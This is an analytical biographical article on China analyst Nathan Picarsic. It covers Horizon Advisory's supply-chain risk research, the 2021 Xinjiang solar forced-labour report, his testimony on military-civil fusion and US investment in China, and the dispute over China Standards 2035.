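# Nathan Picarsic: career and views on China's technology strategy

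## Career, Horizon Advisory and its research method

Nathan Picarsic is an American analyst of China's economic and technology strategy. He and Emily de La Bruyère founded Horizon Advisory, a Washington consultancy that looks for Chinese state involvement in supply chains. He is also a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute on foreign policy and national security. He and de La Bruyère write most of their work together. They mainly argue that Beijing competes through trade, investment and manufacturing capacity, and that American companies and officials have been slow to treat this as a security problem.

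Much of their work is about Chinese industrial policy, meaning the government's use of money, rules and plans to build up chosen industries. The best-known plan is Made in China 2025, which Beijing published in 2015 to move the country into more advanced manufacturing. A presentation from the chip-industry association SEMI (2024) describes it as China's first official announcement that it wanted to master every stage of semiconductor production.

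### Education and posts

Picarsic has a BA from Harvard College and took executive courses at Harvard Business School and the Defense Acquisition University, where the US Defense Department trains the people who buy its equipment. According to a Carnegie Mellon University profile, he worked in start-ups on everything from accounting and strategy to product development, and helped companies write successful proposals for federal research money and find military customers. His published biographies name no employer before Horizon Advisory and give no founding date for the firm. The firm was publishing by 15 March 2020, the date of *Viral Moment*, a report by its two founders on China's plans for the period after COVID-19.

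He and de La Bruyère joined FDD as senior fellows on 19 May 2020. In FDD's press release, *China Experts Emily de La Bruyére And Nate Picarsic Join Foundation* (2020), chief executive Mark Dubowitz praised their ability to "mine Chinese-language sources". The release also credited them as the first Western analysts to document China Standards 2035, a Chinese research project on the country's long-term strategy for technical standards. In March 2021 Picarsic testified for the first time before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. He has also testified before the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The commission's biography of him says he writes regularly for the trade publication *Automotive World*.

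Picarsic still held his two main posts in February 2026, when he and de La Bruyère signed *Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities* (2026), an article in Real Clear Defense, as co-founders of Horizon Advisory and senior fellows at FDD. The evidence for his other posts is a little older and comes from the conference organiser Solar Energy Events. Its speaker biography, which lists sessions up to March 2025, describes him as manager of Futura, a fund that invests in early-stage industrial companies, an adviser to start-ups at Carnegie Mellon's Project Olympus, and a senior fellow at Purdue University's Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy. The organiser's biography for a May 2024 conference gave his Krach title as "Senior Visiting Fellow".

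### What Horizon Advisory sells

Horizon Advisory sells businesses, investors and governments research and data on the risks of dealing with Chinese companies. For example, a manufacturer might want to know whether a supplier has a hidden Chinese parent, or a government buyer might want to know whether a component depends on a company with military ties. In *Supply Chain Resilience in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2022), a slide deck on defence purchasing, the firm argued that armed forces were buying more commercial technology through longer and more complex supply chains while China was gaining control over important links in them.

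Horizon Advisory's public Chip Risk Monitor, for example, turns this concern into a score. The firm's *Monthly Note* (2023) introduced the monitor, which began with four Chinese chip companies: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC. Analysts first assess a company's "objective risk", which covers its closeness to Chinese industrial policy and its ties to the military and to state surveillance. They then use its financial performance and global business to assess "contamination risk", the likelihood that foreign supply chains and investors are exposed to the company. A chipmaker with close military ties and large foreign sales should therefore worry a Western buyer more than one with the same ties that sells only in China. Horizon Advisory calls the combined result a heuristic. It helps users decide which companies to examine first, but a high score does not establish that a company has broken a rule.

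Picarsic sells risk analysis, invests in industrial start-ups and recommends government policy, and these activities can support one another. Stricter rules on Chinese suppliers give companies more reason to pay for vetting and can open a market for new manufacturers elsewhere. The firm is fairly open about the link between regulation and vetting. Horizon Advisory's *Monthly Note* (2024) recommends tighter regulation and the firm's own vetting service in the same sentence.

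Picarsic's connection to the fund Futura is mentioned less often. In the Real Clear Defense article, he and de La Bruyère urged the Pentagon to blacklist more Chinese component makers, partly because this would drive investment into "trusted alternatives". Their author note lists their posts at Horizon Advisory and FDD but omits the fund. His biographies do not list Futura's holdings, so there is no evidence that it owned a competitor of the companies he wanted blacklisted. Readers weighing the advice would still want to know about the fund.

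### Reading strategy in Chinese sources

The firm works almost entirely from open sources, many of them in Chinese. *China's Strategic Aims in Africa*, De La Bruyère's (2020) testimony to the commission that later heard Picarsic, describes the material as evidence on China's "strategic discourse and resource allocations". This means reading what Chinese officials and scholars say the country should do, then checking where the money went.

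De La Bruyère's testimony on minerals follows that pattern. She quoted a 2003 article by Yao Guimei, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Yao argued that if China only bought minerals on the open market, it would pay high prices that others controlled, and that it should explore in Africa and set up its own mining companies there. De La Bruyère then discussed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which produces most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries and jet-engine alloys. In 2007, a group of Chinese companies backed by China's Export-Import Bank obtained mining rights there in a deal initially valued at $9 billion. She saw the deal as part of an effort to control the supply of cobalt and, through it, the industries that need the metal.

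This kind of argument is weakest when it links a text to a deal, because a company may have its own commercial reasons for doing what a scholar recommended. But de La Bruyère had evidence beyond one scholar's opinion. She traced the underlying principle, "Two Markets, Two Resources", to official strategy in the late 1990s and found it again in five-year plans and in Made in China 2025. She explained the principle as protecting China's own market and resources while gaining access to everyone else's. Its repetition in government plans is good evidence that officials held this aim, but does not show how far the aim influenced any particular investment.

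### The 2021 report on solar manufacturers

The firm's research on individual companies has a narrower focus, and its January 2021 report on the solar industry is probably the clearest example. The report examined whether solar companies took part in "labour transfer" programmes in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Through these programmes, the state moves people from poor, often Uyghur, areas into factory jobs. Beijing presents the programmes as training and poverty relief. Four producers in Xinjiang made nearly half of the world's polysilicon, the highly refined silicon in most solar panels.

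Horizon Advisory's researchers had no inside informants and relied on state media reports, government notices and company statements, where they found what they called "indicators of forced labor". According to Greentech Media's *Solar Industry Pushed to Examine Supply Chain After Reports of Forced Labor*, the companies concerned included JinkoSolar, the world's largest panel maker, and polysilicon producers with well over a third of global capacity.

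The evidence, detailed by S&P Global (2021), was stronger for some companies than for others. A local government agency in Xinjiang had reported in 2020 that a JinkoSolar subsidiary qualified for subsidies for "absorbing" labourers and "recruiting Xinjiang nationals". Horizon Advisory found that GCL-Poly, a polysilicon producer, had received transferred workers. For Daqo New Energy, which supplied polysilicon to JinkoSolar, Trina and LONGi, the firm pointed to an "intertwined" relationship with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions for rights abuses. This connection is serious, but it does not show that transferred workers were at a Daqo plant. In April 2021, *Secrecy and Abuse Claims Haunt China's Solar Factories in Xinjiang*, a Bloomberg investigation by Murtaugh, Murphy and colleagues (2021), still described Daqo as the only producer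 in the region that researchers had not linked to the transfer programme.

Even a clear record of a transfer does not show whether the worker was free to refuse. The case for calling the work forced rests on conditions across Xinjiang. Rune Steenberg, a Berlin-based specialist on the region, told Bloomberg that people who turned down a factory contract risked repercussions for themselves and their families. The US Department of Labor similarly holds that the work is not voluntary when minorities live under constant surveillance and the threat of internment. These conditions are a strong reason to distrust any transfer in the region, but they do not establish how many workers at a given factory were coerced or how managers treated them.

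Some of the public discussion went further than the documents. Picarsic told Greentech Media that "rampant" was "possibly the right term" for the problem because the industry was concentrated in a few Chinese companies. He was inferring this from the structure of the supply chain, where material from many plants mixes together. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group, headlined its post *New Report China's Solar Companies Use Forced Labor*, stating as fact what the firm had called "indicators". It was also unclear how much Xinjiang polysilicon had reached American roofs. S&P Global found that four of the top US panel suppliers in late 2020 bought polysilicon or other components from the region, but could not say how many of the panels contained them.

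In a letter to customers on 8 January, a JinkoSolar manager called the report's contents "false and misleading", and a company spokesman said the report did not "demonstrate forced labor in our facilities". The company also said it had arranged for its US supply chain to use polysilicon from outside Xinjiang, but a month earlier it had told the US securities regulator that some of its products for the American market could contain material from the region. Daqo declared a "zero-tolerance policy" on forced labour. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called forced-labour allegations in general "the biggest lie of the century".

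Picarsic answered such denials by saying that companies with nothing to hide would let in independent auditors and journalists. Two Bloomberg reporters flew to Xinjiang in March 2021 after weeks of asking for factory tours. Police met them on the plane, agents followed them for three days and deleted their photographs, and none of the plants let them in. The few workers they managed to approach said their company would not allow them to speak to outsiders.

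Other researchers largely found the same thing in the documents, which was the best available check without access to the factories. Bloomberg's reporters cited a 2019 report in which GCL-Poly said it had accepted 121 poor minority workers from southern Xinjiang. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies the transfer programmes, found a local government's post from June 2017 with photographs of workers about to leave for companies including East Hope, an aluminium smelter that later also made polysilicon. He also found a government statement that the parent company of Xinte, another polysilicon producer, would take up to 300 workers from Hotan, a largely Uyghur area. Murtaugh and colleagues noted that Horizon Advisory's findings fitted many of Zenz's documents. Both Horizon Advisory and Zenz relied on public statements by companies and the state, so their agreement makes a misreading less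 likely but provides no evidence from inside the plants.

In May 2021, Sheffield Hallam University published a larger study, *In Broad Daylight*, which traced the whole solar supply chain from quartz to finished panel. It identified 11 companies engaged in labour transfers, four more in industrial parks that had accepted transferred workers, and 90 Chinese and international companies whose supply chains were affected. The study also tied Daqo more closely to the problem through its raw materials. According to Bernreuter Research's *New report reveals the PV industry's deep ties to forced labor*, Daqo bought more than a third of its silicon metal from Xinjiang Hoshine, which had received $9.7 million in subsidies from the Production and Construction Corps in 2019. Horizon Advisory's report has held up well on its main point, that solar manufacturing in Xinjiang was tied to the transfer programmes.

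### Later supply-chain reports

The firm kept studying the solar industry but shifted its focus from labour to Chinese ownership and state support. Its report *Sunburn* argues, according to a summary by the trade lobby Coalition for Prosperous America, that Chinese manufacturers receive subsidies at every stage of production, sell below cost until foreign competitors close, and then build assembly plants in the United States to collect American tax credits. The report put the 2023 subsidies at $189.4 million for LONGi and $191 million for JA Solar. It also accused the main US solar trade association of serving Chinese interests, citing its lobbying against tariffs and the presence of Chinese-owned companies on its board. Those facts also fit a simpler explanation, that American installers oppose tariffs because they want cheap panels.

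Horizon Advisory's *Buyer Beware*, from late 2025, better demonstrates the firm's method. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US law passed that year, restricts clean-energy tax credits for companies under Chinese ownership or influence and for projects that depend on them. The Treasury had until the end of 2026 to write the detailed rules, so buyers had to guess which suppliers would qualify. Horizon Advisory proposed checking suppliers' ownership, minority investments, technology, manufacturing, place of business and personnel.

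Horizon Advisory thinks a company's own description is not enough, and its research on SEG Solar shows why. SEG began as the American division of a Chinese panel maker, Jiangsu Seraphim, and announced in 2023 that it had become independent. Its website listed locations in the United States, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Spain. Horizon Advisory's researchers searched Chinese corporate registries and found SEG Solar (Jiangsu), a company in Nanjing with the same web address. They then found in shipping records that 98.1 percent of the Nanjing company's shipments went to the United States, mainly to SEG's manufacturing arm.

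Even when a company's ownership was public, it could be a poor guide to how much the company relied on a Chinese partner. Illuminate USA, an Ohio solar panel maker, is 51 percent American-owned, and China's LONGi holds the rest. Yet it appeared to rely on LONGi's technology, and LONGi had reportedly brought in more than 100 Chinese nationals to lead production.

This kind of evidence is firmer than an interpretation of Chinese strategy, because anyone with access to the registries and shipping data can repeat the search. But it cannot settle whether a Nanjing supplier or a LONGi licence disqualifies a panel from a tax credit, which depends on the Treasury's rules. Horizon Advisory stated in a disclaimer that naming a company did not imply it had broken the law.

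In the February 2026 article in Real Clear Defense, Picarsic and de La Bruyère extended the same concern to electronics. They wrote about "Hidden Huaweis", little-known Chinese companies whose parts are deeply embedded in American systems. They singled out LiDAR, a laser sensor with civilian and military uses, and optical transceivers, which turn a data centre's digital signals into light for transmission by fibre. By their figures, China holds about 90 percent of the LiDAR market, and Innolight and another Chinese company together hold over 60 percent of the transceiver market. Innolight supplies Google and Nvidia.

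They wanted the Pentagon to add such companies to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, and to gain the power to block purchases from them and American investment in them at once. They based their case partly on military-civil fusion, China's national strategy of sharing technology, money and people between its civilian economy and its military. They also warned that a manufacturer could hide a kill switch in a transceiver's firmware, or use it to slip malicious code into the systems that train AI models, but they cited no case of either. The market shares are a reasonable argument for finding second suppliers, but the sabotage claim would need evidence from the devices, which corporate registries and shipping records cannot provide.

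## Military-civil fusion and American capital, 2019 to 2022

Picarsic and de La Bruyère have written about military-civil fusion since at least May 2019, when they contributed a paper on it to a Naval Postgraduate School symposium on defence purchasing. The slides, Long Term Strategy Group's *Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), call it a "misunderstood Chinese grand strategy". They include a Chinese explanation of its appeal: foreign governments limit the advanced technology that China's military can obtain, but Chinese private companies face fewer restrictions.

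### What they mean by fusion

Chinese leaders had long wanted civilian industry to support the armed forces. In *How to Beat China's Military-Civil Fusion* (The American Interest, 2020), Picarsic and de La Bruyère traced this goal to Mao Zedong, who directed national resources into military industry under a policy Chinese writers call "military-civil combination". By the 1980s and 1990s, in their account, Beijing had decided that civilian companies were becoming a major source of military technology, and that global trade gave those companies access to foreign research and supply chains. Under the updated policy, military-civil fusion, technology and money would move in both directions between the military and civilian sectors, and a civilian company's position abroad would count as a form of national power.

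In FDD's *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion* (2021), they illustrated this with the train maker CRRC. They argued that military orders let such companies run their factories at greater capacity, which lowers costs and helps them underbid foreign rivals. Boston bought subway cars from CRRC and could come to depend on it for parts and servicing. That could give Beijing leverage over the city even though no weapons or secrets change hands. They gave no case of Beijing using such leverage.

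They call fusion a strategy of the whole state because so many institutions take part. China's industry ministry and its defence-industry agency assign fusion mandates and funding to research institutes, investment funds, companies and industrial parks. The definition's main weakness is its breadth. If subway cars count, few large Chinese exporters fall outside it, and it is hard to say what evidence would clear a company.

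Picarsic (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, dated military-civil fusion to Hu Jintao "in the 1990s". This is defensible but easy to misread, because Hu did not become China's leader until 2002. The American Interest article gives the year as 1999, and the FDD monograph identifies Hu as vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Hu took that post in September 1999, so "the 1990s" can mean only the last months of the decade. The Communist Party's 17th congress formally called for a fusion strategy in 2007 (the testimony calls it the "People's Congress", which is the legislature), and Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015.

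Picarsic and de La Bruyère connect fusion to "Two Markets, Two Resources", a planning principle de La Bruyère had already described to the commission. They published a full study of it in November 2020. In their reading, Beijing wants other countries to depend on China while it limits its own dependence on them. According to the commission's summary of Horizon Advisory's *Two Markets, Two Resources*, three decades of Chinese expansion in African mining and energy gave Chinese companies control over critical parts of global supply chains and left many African countries in debt to China and dependent on its trade.

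In his testimony four months later, Picarsic cited the study as evidence that Beijing also seeks a lopsided position in global finance. Africa is an imperfect guide to Beijing's aims there, because a small economy that trades with a very large one will usually be the more dependent partner, whatever either government intends, and because the US economy is large.

### How far fusion has succeeded

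Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai made the main case against the alarm in Washington in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, published in January 2021 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They agreed that Beijing wanted fusion but called it "primarily aspirational". State-owned conglomerates still dominated military contracts. Private companies struggled with licensing and secrecy rules and could often earn more from commercial customers, so only a small proportion had worked on defence projects. Kania and Laskai thought that Chinese leaders talked about fusion so much because decades of reform had disappointed them. They added that Chinese experts still saw the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion.

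They also disputed the belief that Chinese law obliges every company to take part. They wrote that the party-state can make a company hand over technology without a law, but that fusion seemed to rely more on incentives than on coercion. An order can extract a particular invention, but it cannot create a network of companies and laboratories that want to work with the military. They worried that blanket suspicion would produce poorly targeted restrictions, and cited a May 2020 order on student visas that defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology, a definition that describes technology transfer in general.

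The China Project's *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023), a podcast with Kania, discussed how analysts' perceptions of fusion had informed American policy, including the chip restrictions of October 2022.

Picarsic and de La Bruyère accepted more of this criticism than their tone suggests. In 2020 they described fusion as a way to make up for China's "limited capacity for fundamental innovation" and considered its reliance on foreign technology its great vulnerability. Their best reply is the FDD monograph's list of completed projects and deals. Beidou, China's satellite navigation system, serves both military aircraft and car-sharing companies. AVIC, a state-owned maker of fighter planes, bought the Alabama engine maker Continental Motors in 2011, and one of its subsidiaries bought Minnesota's Cirrus Aircraft the same year.

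But state-owned defence groups did much of the work on Beidou, and AVIC is one of those groups, so both examples fit Kania and Laskai's description of who dominates the sector. The monograph's evidence on commercial technology companies is weaker. Much of it consists of cooperation agreements, attendance at military trade fairs and promotional language. This shows that companies wanted to be associated with fusion, but it doesn't show what they delivered.

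Other specialists also warned against dismissing military-civil fusion. In *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited a Reuters report that the genomics company BGI was collaborating with the Chinese military. Yang (2021) noted in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that such a long programme might not show results in the short run.

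Kania and Laskai make the stronger case about how much China had achieved by 2021. But their point about incentives gives Picarsic a good reason to study investment, because if money draws companies into defence work, it matters who supplies it.

### The March 2021 testimony

Picarsic took up that question on 19 March 2021, at a commission hearing on American investment in China. He began by contrasting China with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The Soviet Union tried to be self-sufficient, and trade came to around 5 percent of its economic activity, while China's trade has exceeded 30 percent of its GDP since the early 1990s. Washington could build its Soviet policy around containment, but China already participates in the markets that a containment policy would close to it. In 2020 it accounted for 24 percent of the volume in global equity capital markets.

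The most direct risk he saw was that American money would help pay for China's military development. Investment could also bring Chinese partners close to sensitive technology, infrastructure and data. He worried too that American investors whose returns depend on Chinese companies would have a reason to resist restrictions on those companies. His most speculative point concerned what he called the "cost of empire". The closed Soviet system was expensive to run, but China might use foreign capital to develop surveillance technology and even profit from it.

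He proposed to rank investments by three considerations:

- **The target.** Officials would look at its links to fusion, industrial policy and human rights abuses, how close it is to the government, and whether it merely collects technology or applies it to military uses.
- **The parties.** They would ask how much capital the actors on each side hold, and whose it is.
- **The size of the stake.** They would weigh how much the American money matters to the target, and how much the target could contribute to fusion.

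Besides ranking, Picarsic recommended that Congress debate China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that gives Chinese goods ordinary tariff treatment, and require disclosure of American capital that supports military-civil fusion. He said the government should consider restricting outbound investment that directly supports the Chinese military, and that allies should coordinate controls on technology exports, as they did through the Cold War committee COCOM. He also wanted companies to do more of their own due diligence on Chinese partners, the kind of work his firm sells.

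If resources were short, Washington should start with the applied research organisations and systems integrators that turn technology into military capability. Companies and funds that mainly gather technology could come later.

### From an index fund to a nuclear weapons academy

Picarsic gave the example of Vanguard's Emerging Markets Stock Index fund, which many Americans hold in their retirement accounts. The fund held shares in Lier Chemical, a Chinese company that mainly makes pesticides and chemical ingredients for drugs. The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), a key research institution in China's nuclear weapons programme, owned Lier's controlling shareholder, Sichuan Jiuyuan Investment Holding Group.

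CAEP was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, but the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies included neither CAEP nor Lier. Picarsic used this gap to criticise trade and investment restrictions that apply to named organisations. A weapons institute can own a holding company that owns an ordinary business, and an index fund can then buy shares in that business without breaking any rule.

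The ownership chain is real, but it does not show that American savings pay for nuclear weapons. When an index fund buys existing shares on a stock exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them, not to Lier or CAEP. Lier gains indirectly if foreign demand raises its share price. If that demand raised the price by 1 percent, for example, a company that would have raised $100 million by issuing new shares could raise $101 million. The benefit is small, and it arises only when the company sells new shares or uses its higher value to borrow more cheaply.

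Picarsic did not give the size of Vanguard's stake in Lier, so the example does not address his third consideration. He also placed CAEP's investment arm among the collectors of technology, his second priority, so the example ranks lower in his scheme than its prominence suggests. The more plausible concern is that Lier benefits CAEP. Lier called itself a "military-to-civilian company" and received subsidies for its part in fusion projects. Picarsic and de La Bruyère later argued in the monograph that such spin-offs earn revenue for the fusion system by selling technology that came from the military, an argument that would apply to Lier even without Vanguard's investment.

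According to the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021), the commission's vice-chair, Robin Cleveland, pressed Picarsic on the amounts, observing that the American stakes in companies such as Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, did not appear substantial. Picarsic answered that money invested in a Chinese military company lowers its cost of capital and does not go to an American competitor, which "immediately doubles the value" at stake. He added that American backing also gives the company legitimacy in other markets.

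The doubling is hard to accept because it holds only if each dollar would otherwise have gone to an American rival that was short of money. An emerging-markets fund would more likely have bought shares in Brazil or India. The point about legitimacy is stronger, but he offered no way to measure it. Cleveland praised his account of opportunity costs and then asked again, "what's the actual value?" After hearing all three witnesses on the panel, she concluded that they had "broadened the problem rather than narrowed it".

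Derek Scissors, another commissioner, wanted the witnesses to name the sectors that Congress should restrict. Picarsic proposed starting with China's own plans, then filtering by China's market position, whether one country could control a whole supply chain, and military relevance. Jason Arterburn, of the research group C4ADS, named specific fields, including semiconductors, batteries and biotechnology. Roy Kamphausen asked what was new about fusion when Chinese leaders had pursued similar policies for so long. Picarsic conceded that the change within China had been "largely evolutionary" and said the urgency came from new technologies whose rules might soon be fixed for years.

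A week earlier, a federal court had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because it "lacked substantial evidence". Carte Goodwin asked whether such defeats would weaken political support for restrictions. Picarsic expected they would and proposed better public documentation. He suspected that neither side in the Xiaomi case had used all the available material, though he had not studied the filings closely.

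Michael Wessel then suggested reversing the burden of proof, so that Washington would restrict companies first and let them earn their way off the lists. Picarsic agreed in principle but said he had no concrete suggestions for how to do it. This fits awkwardly with his earlier answer, because a presumption of guilt would avoid the court's objection that better documentation was meant to meet. Weinstein (2021), who testified beside him, took the case as a sign that the Pentagon's definition might have been too broad, and wanted each agency to write a narrower one for its own work.

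### Venture capital in both directions

Picarsic's argument was stronger for private investment. A venture capital firm normally buys new shares, so its money goes to the company, and it often also supplies advice and contacts. He was especially concerned about American firms that invest alongside government guidance funds, the Chinese state-backed funds that steer capital into industries the government has chosen. SVB Capital, an arm of Silicon Valley Bank, launched funds with a Shanghai district government in 2009, and people familiar with the deal said at the time that it gave the firm access to a guidance fund.

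His main case was IDG Capital, an early backer of the Chinese internet companies Baidu and Tencent. IDG's investors included Texas public pension funds and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. IDG had also backed ASR Microelectronics, a chip company that Picarsic linked to fusion programmes. A Shanghai state company that ran a guidance fund also invested in ASR. Picarsic acknowledged in a footnote that public records did not show whether the state company's investment came from that fund or from another part of the company.

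Chinese state funding may also achieve less than its size suggests. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 funds dedicated to military-civil fusion since 2015, expected to total over $68.5 billion. They found some evidence that the funds did not spend everything they raised, and asked whether some simply passed money back to the state-owned defence industry. An American firm that invests alongside such a fund shares the fund's priorities, as Picarsic said, but the partnership may produce little for the military.

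He and de La Bruyère were also concerned about Chinese money in American venture funds, the subject of *The Weaponization of Capital*, which they published in September 2022. In the 2020 *American Interest* article, they had described how a Chinese fund with a fusion mandate becomes a limited partner, an investor that contributes money to a venture fund without managing it. The stake gives the Chinese fund indirect access to start-ups, their founders and information about their inventions. They wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to cover these stakes.

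The route is plausible because venture funds know a lot about young companies that publish almost nothing. But how much a limited partner learns depends on its agreement with the fund, and the 2020 article gave no example of an invention leaking this way.

### What has become law

American policy has since moved closest to Picarsic's views on outbound investment screening. Under such screening, a government reviews or prohibits its own residents' investments in sensitive foreign companies. Picarsic did not originate the idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* dates congressional efforts to 2016, and he referred the commission to a 2020 bill by Senator Robert Casey.

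President Biden ordered restrictions on outbound investment in August 2023, and the Treasury's programme took effect on 2 January 2025. It required investors to notify the government of some deals with Chinese companies in semiconductors and artificial intelligence, and prohibited others, including some in quantum technology. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule that would replace the existing one. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, signed on 18 December 2025, gave the programme a statutory basis.

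The Treasury announced its proposal on 22 October 2026. It would add hypersonic systems, supercomputing and biotechnology. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes a flat prohibition on investment in any Chinese AI system. Public comments are due by 7 December, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

These restrictions mainly cover whole fields of technology, whoever works in them, so they avoid part of the problem Picarsic had identified with lists of names. The proposal would also give the Pentagon's list more force. If the target of a deal, or one of its affiliates or subsidiaries, is on the list, a deal that would otherwise require only notification would be prohibited. In May 2021, Picarsic and de La Bruyère had complained that the list had "no teeth on its own" and asked for the existing ban on investment in listed companies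 to cover private equity and debt.

Treasury's proposed rule would still not cover the Vanguard example. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases. The current programme has a similar exception, and McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains that investors lose it if they acquire rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. Index funds seldom acquire such rights.

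This distinction makes sense given the aim of the 2023 order, which stressed the intangible benefits that come with American investment and help companies succeed. A venture capitalist can recruit managers and introduce customers, while an index fund mostly holds shares. Washington has therefore acted on Picarsic's concern about private deals but not on his concern about retirement savings.

The act's effect on investment is uncertain. In *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (January 2026), Skadden did not expect it to have a major impact on the flow of American money abroad, but this was before the Treasury proposed its much broader prohibitions. Rhodium Group credits the House select committee on China with driving the act. Picarsic gave that committee a statement in 2023, though this does not establish that he influenced the law. Rhodium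 also expects Washington to use trade deals to press its partners to adopt similar screening, an approach Picarsic suggested in 2021.

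## China Standards 2035 and the dispute over it, from 2020

In April 2020, Picarsic and de La Bruyère warned that Beijing was preparing to shape the technical standards for the next generation of technology. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as Wi-Fi or the dimensions of a shipping container, that lets products from different makers work together or be compared.

### How companies make standards and profit from them

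International standards are usually voluntary. Engineers, mostly from private companies, bring proposals to a committee and try to agree on a text. Who votes depends on the organisation, as Kennedy (2026) explains in *The Power of Innovation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Countries vote at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency; national standards organisations at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); companies at 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks; and individual engineers at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which develops Wi-Fi.

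A company can profit from having its patented inventions included in a standard such as 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Companies proposed competing designs to 3GPP, whose members chose which ones went into the specification. Some of those designs contained patented inventions. If nobody can build a compliant phone without a particular invention, its patent is "standard-essential" and phone makers need a licence to use it. A royalty of $1 on each of 500 million phones, for example, would bring the patent's owner $500 million, even if the owner never made a phone.

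A company also gains when the standard matches equipment it already builds, because its rivals have to adapt. Later products build on the same specification, so switching is expensive. Seaman (2020) calls this a lock-in effect in *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization*. Companies also benefit from access to the standards committees. According to Kennedy, when American restrictions threatened to shut Huawei out of standards bodies in 2019, the company concluded that exclusion would put it 6 to 18 months behind its competitors.

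Chinese companies first took part in this system as customers, paying high royalties on second-generation mobile technology and DVD players. Seaman estimates that the telecoms royalties alone cost them tens of billions of dollars. In 2003 Beijing proposed WAPI, its own alternative to Wi-Fi, and tried to make it compulsory. The attempt failed because almost all the leading companies, including China's Lenovo, opposed it.

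### The research project and the April 2020 warning

The Standardization Administration of China announced China Standards 2035 in January 2018, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering started the research that March. SESEC (2019), a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported that more than 300 experts from research institutions had contributed and the team had consulted foreign standards bodies, including the American one. The researchers wanted a simpler domestic system and a larger Chinese role abroad. One of their four tasks was to bring military and civilian standards together, as the policy of military-civil fusion required.

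Chinese officials were open about the competitive aim. Asia Times reported that Dai Hong, an official at the standards agency, said global standards for technologies such as artificial intelligence and cloud computing were still forming, so the timing was right for China to set its own.

Picarsic and de La Bruyère presented their argument in TechCrunch, a technology news site, and in Horizon Advisory's reports on standards. They relied heavily on "Main Points of National Standardization Work in 2020", a work plan that Beijing released in March. In *Power is 'up for grabs'*, Kharpal's (2020) article for CNBC, Picarsic and de La Bruyère said the plan gave an insight into what the final China Standards 2035 blueprint might contain. CNBC expected the blueprint before the end of the year.

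The work plan covered sectors from agriculture to manufacturing. It called for new standards in 5G, artificial intelligence, cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network). It also called for China to submit more proposals to international bodies. De La Bruyère told CNBC that "power in the world is up for grabs" and that nobody yet led in these technologies, which gave China the chance to decide who would.

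The work plan was good evidence of what officials meant to do in 2020, but a weaker guide to a 15-year strategy. Much of it had an ordinary domestic purpose. Andrew Polk of the Beijing consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that requirements in China differed from city to city and even from month to month. Even a government that only wanted to fix this would need a long list of new standards.

Picarsic added that the more standards Beijing defined, the more of the associated data would fall under Chinese rules on data storage and access. But a standard specifies how devices communicate and doesn't by itself give a government access to their data. Governments normally get data through the companies and servers they can reach. A German phone company could pay Huawei to use a patent, buy equipment from Ericsson and keep its customers' data in Germany. Picarsic's concern is more plausible when a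 Chinese company also builds or runs the network.

### Were they the first Western analysts to document it?

FDD's official biography of Picarsic and its 2020 press release both say that he and his co-author were the first to identify China Standards 2035. Earlier publications contradict this. USITO, an office that represents American technology companies in China, described the project's launch in March 2018 in a notice titled *CAE Commences Research on China Standards 2035*. SESEC covered the announcement in January 2018 and published a longer account of the research in December 2019. Seaman, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, gave the project its own section in January 2020 and found its military aims worrying.

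Bowen (2020) had already made a similar argument in *Beijing's Promotion of PRC Technical Standards*, written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission dated 6 March. He predicted that the plan would help organisations under Communist Party control dictate technical standards, and said Beijing might publish it early that year unless the pandemic caused a delay.

It is more plausible that Picarsic and de La Bruyère helped make the project widely known. The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document* (2022) dates the headlines about it to April 2020, the month the pair's article appeared. A Chinese article, quoted in Finadium's *China Standards 2035 are the "real key" to Sino-US tech competition*, noted that the March work plan had drawn little coverage in China but a lot of attention abroad.

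### What Beijing says at home

In 2021, Picarsic and de La Bruyère tried to show that Chinese officials saw standards as instruments of power. With Rush Doshi, a specialist in Chinese strategy, and John Ferguson, they wrote *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The paper compared what the Chinese government and companies told foreigners about telecommunications with what they said at home.

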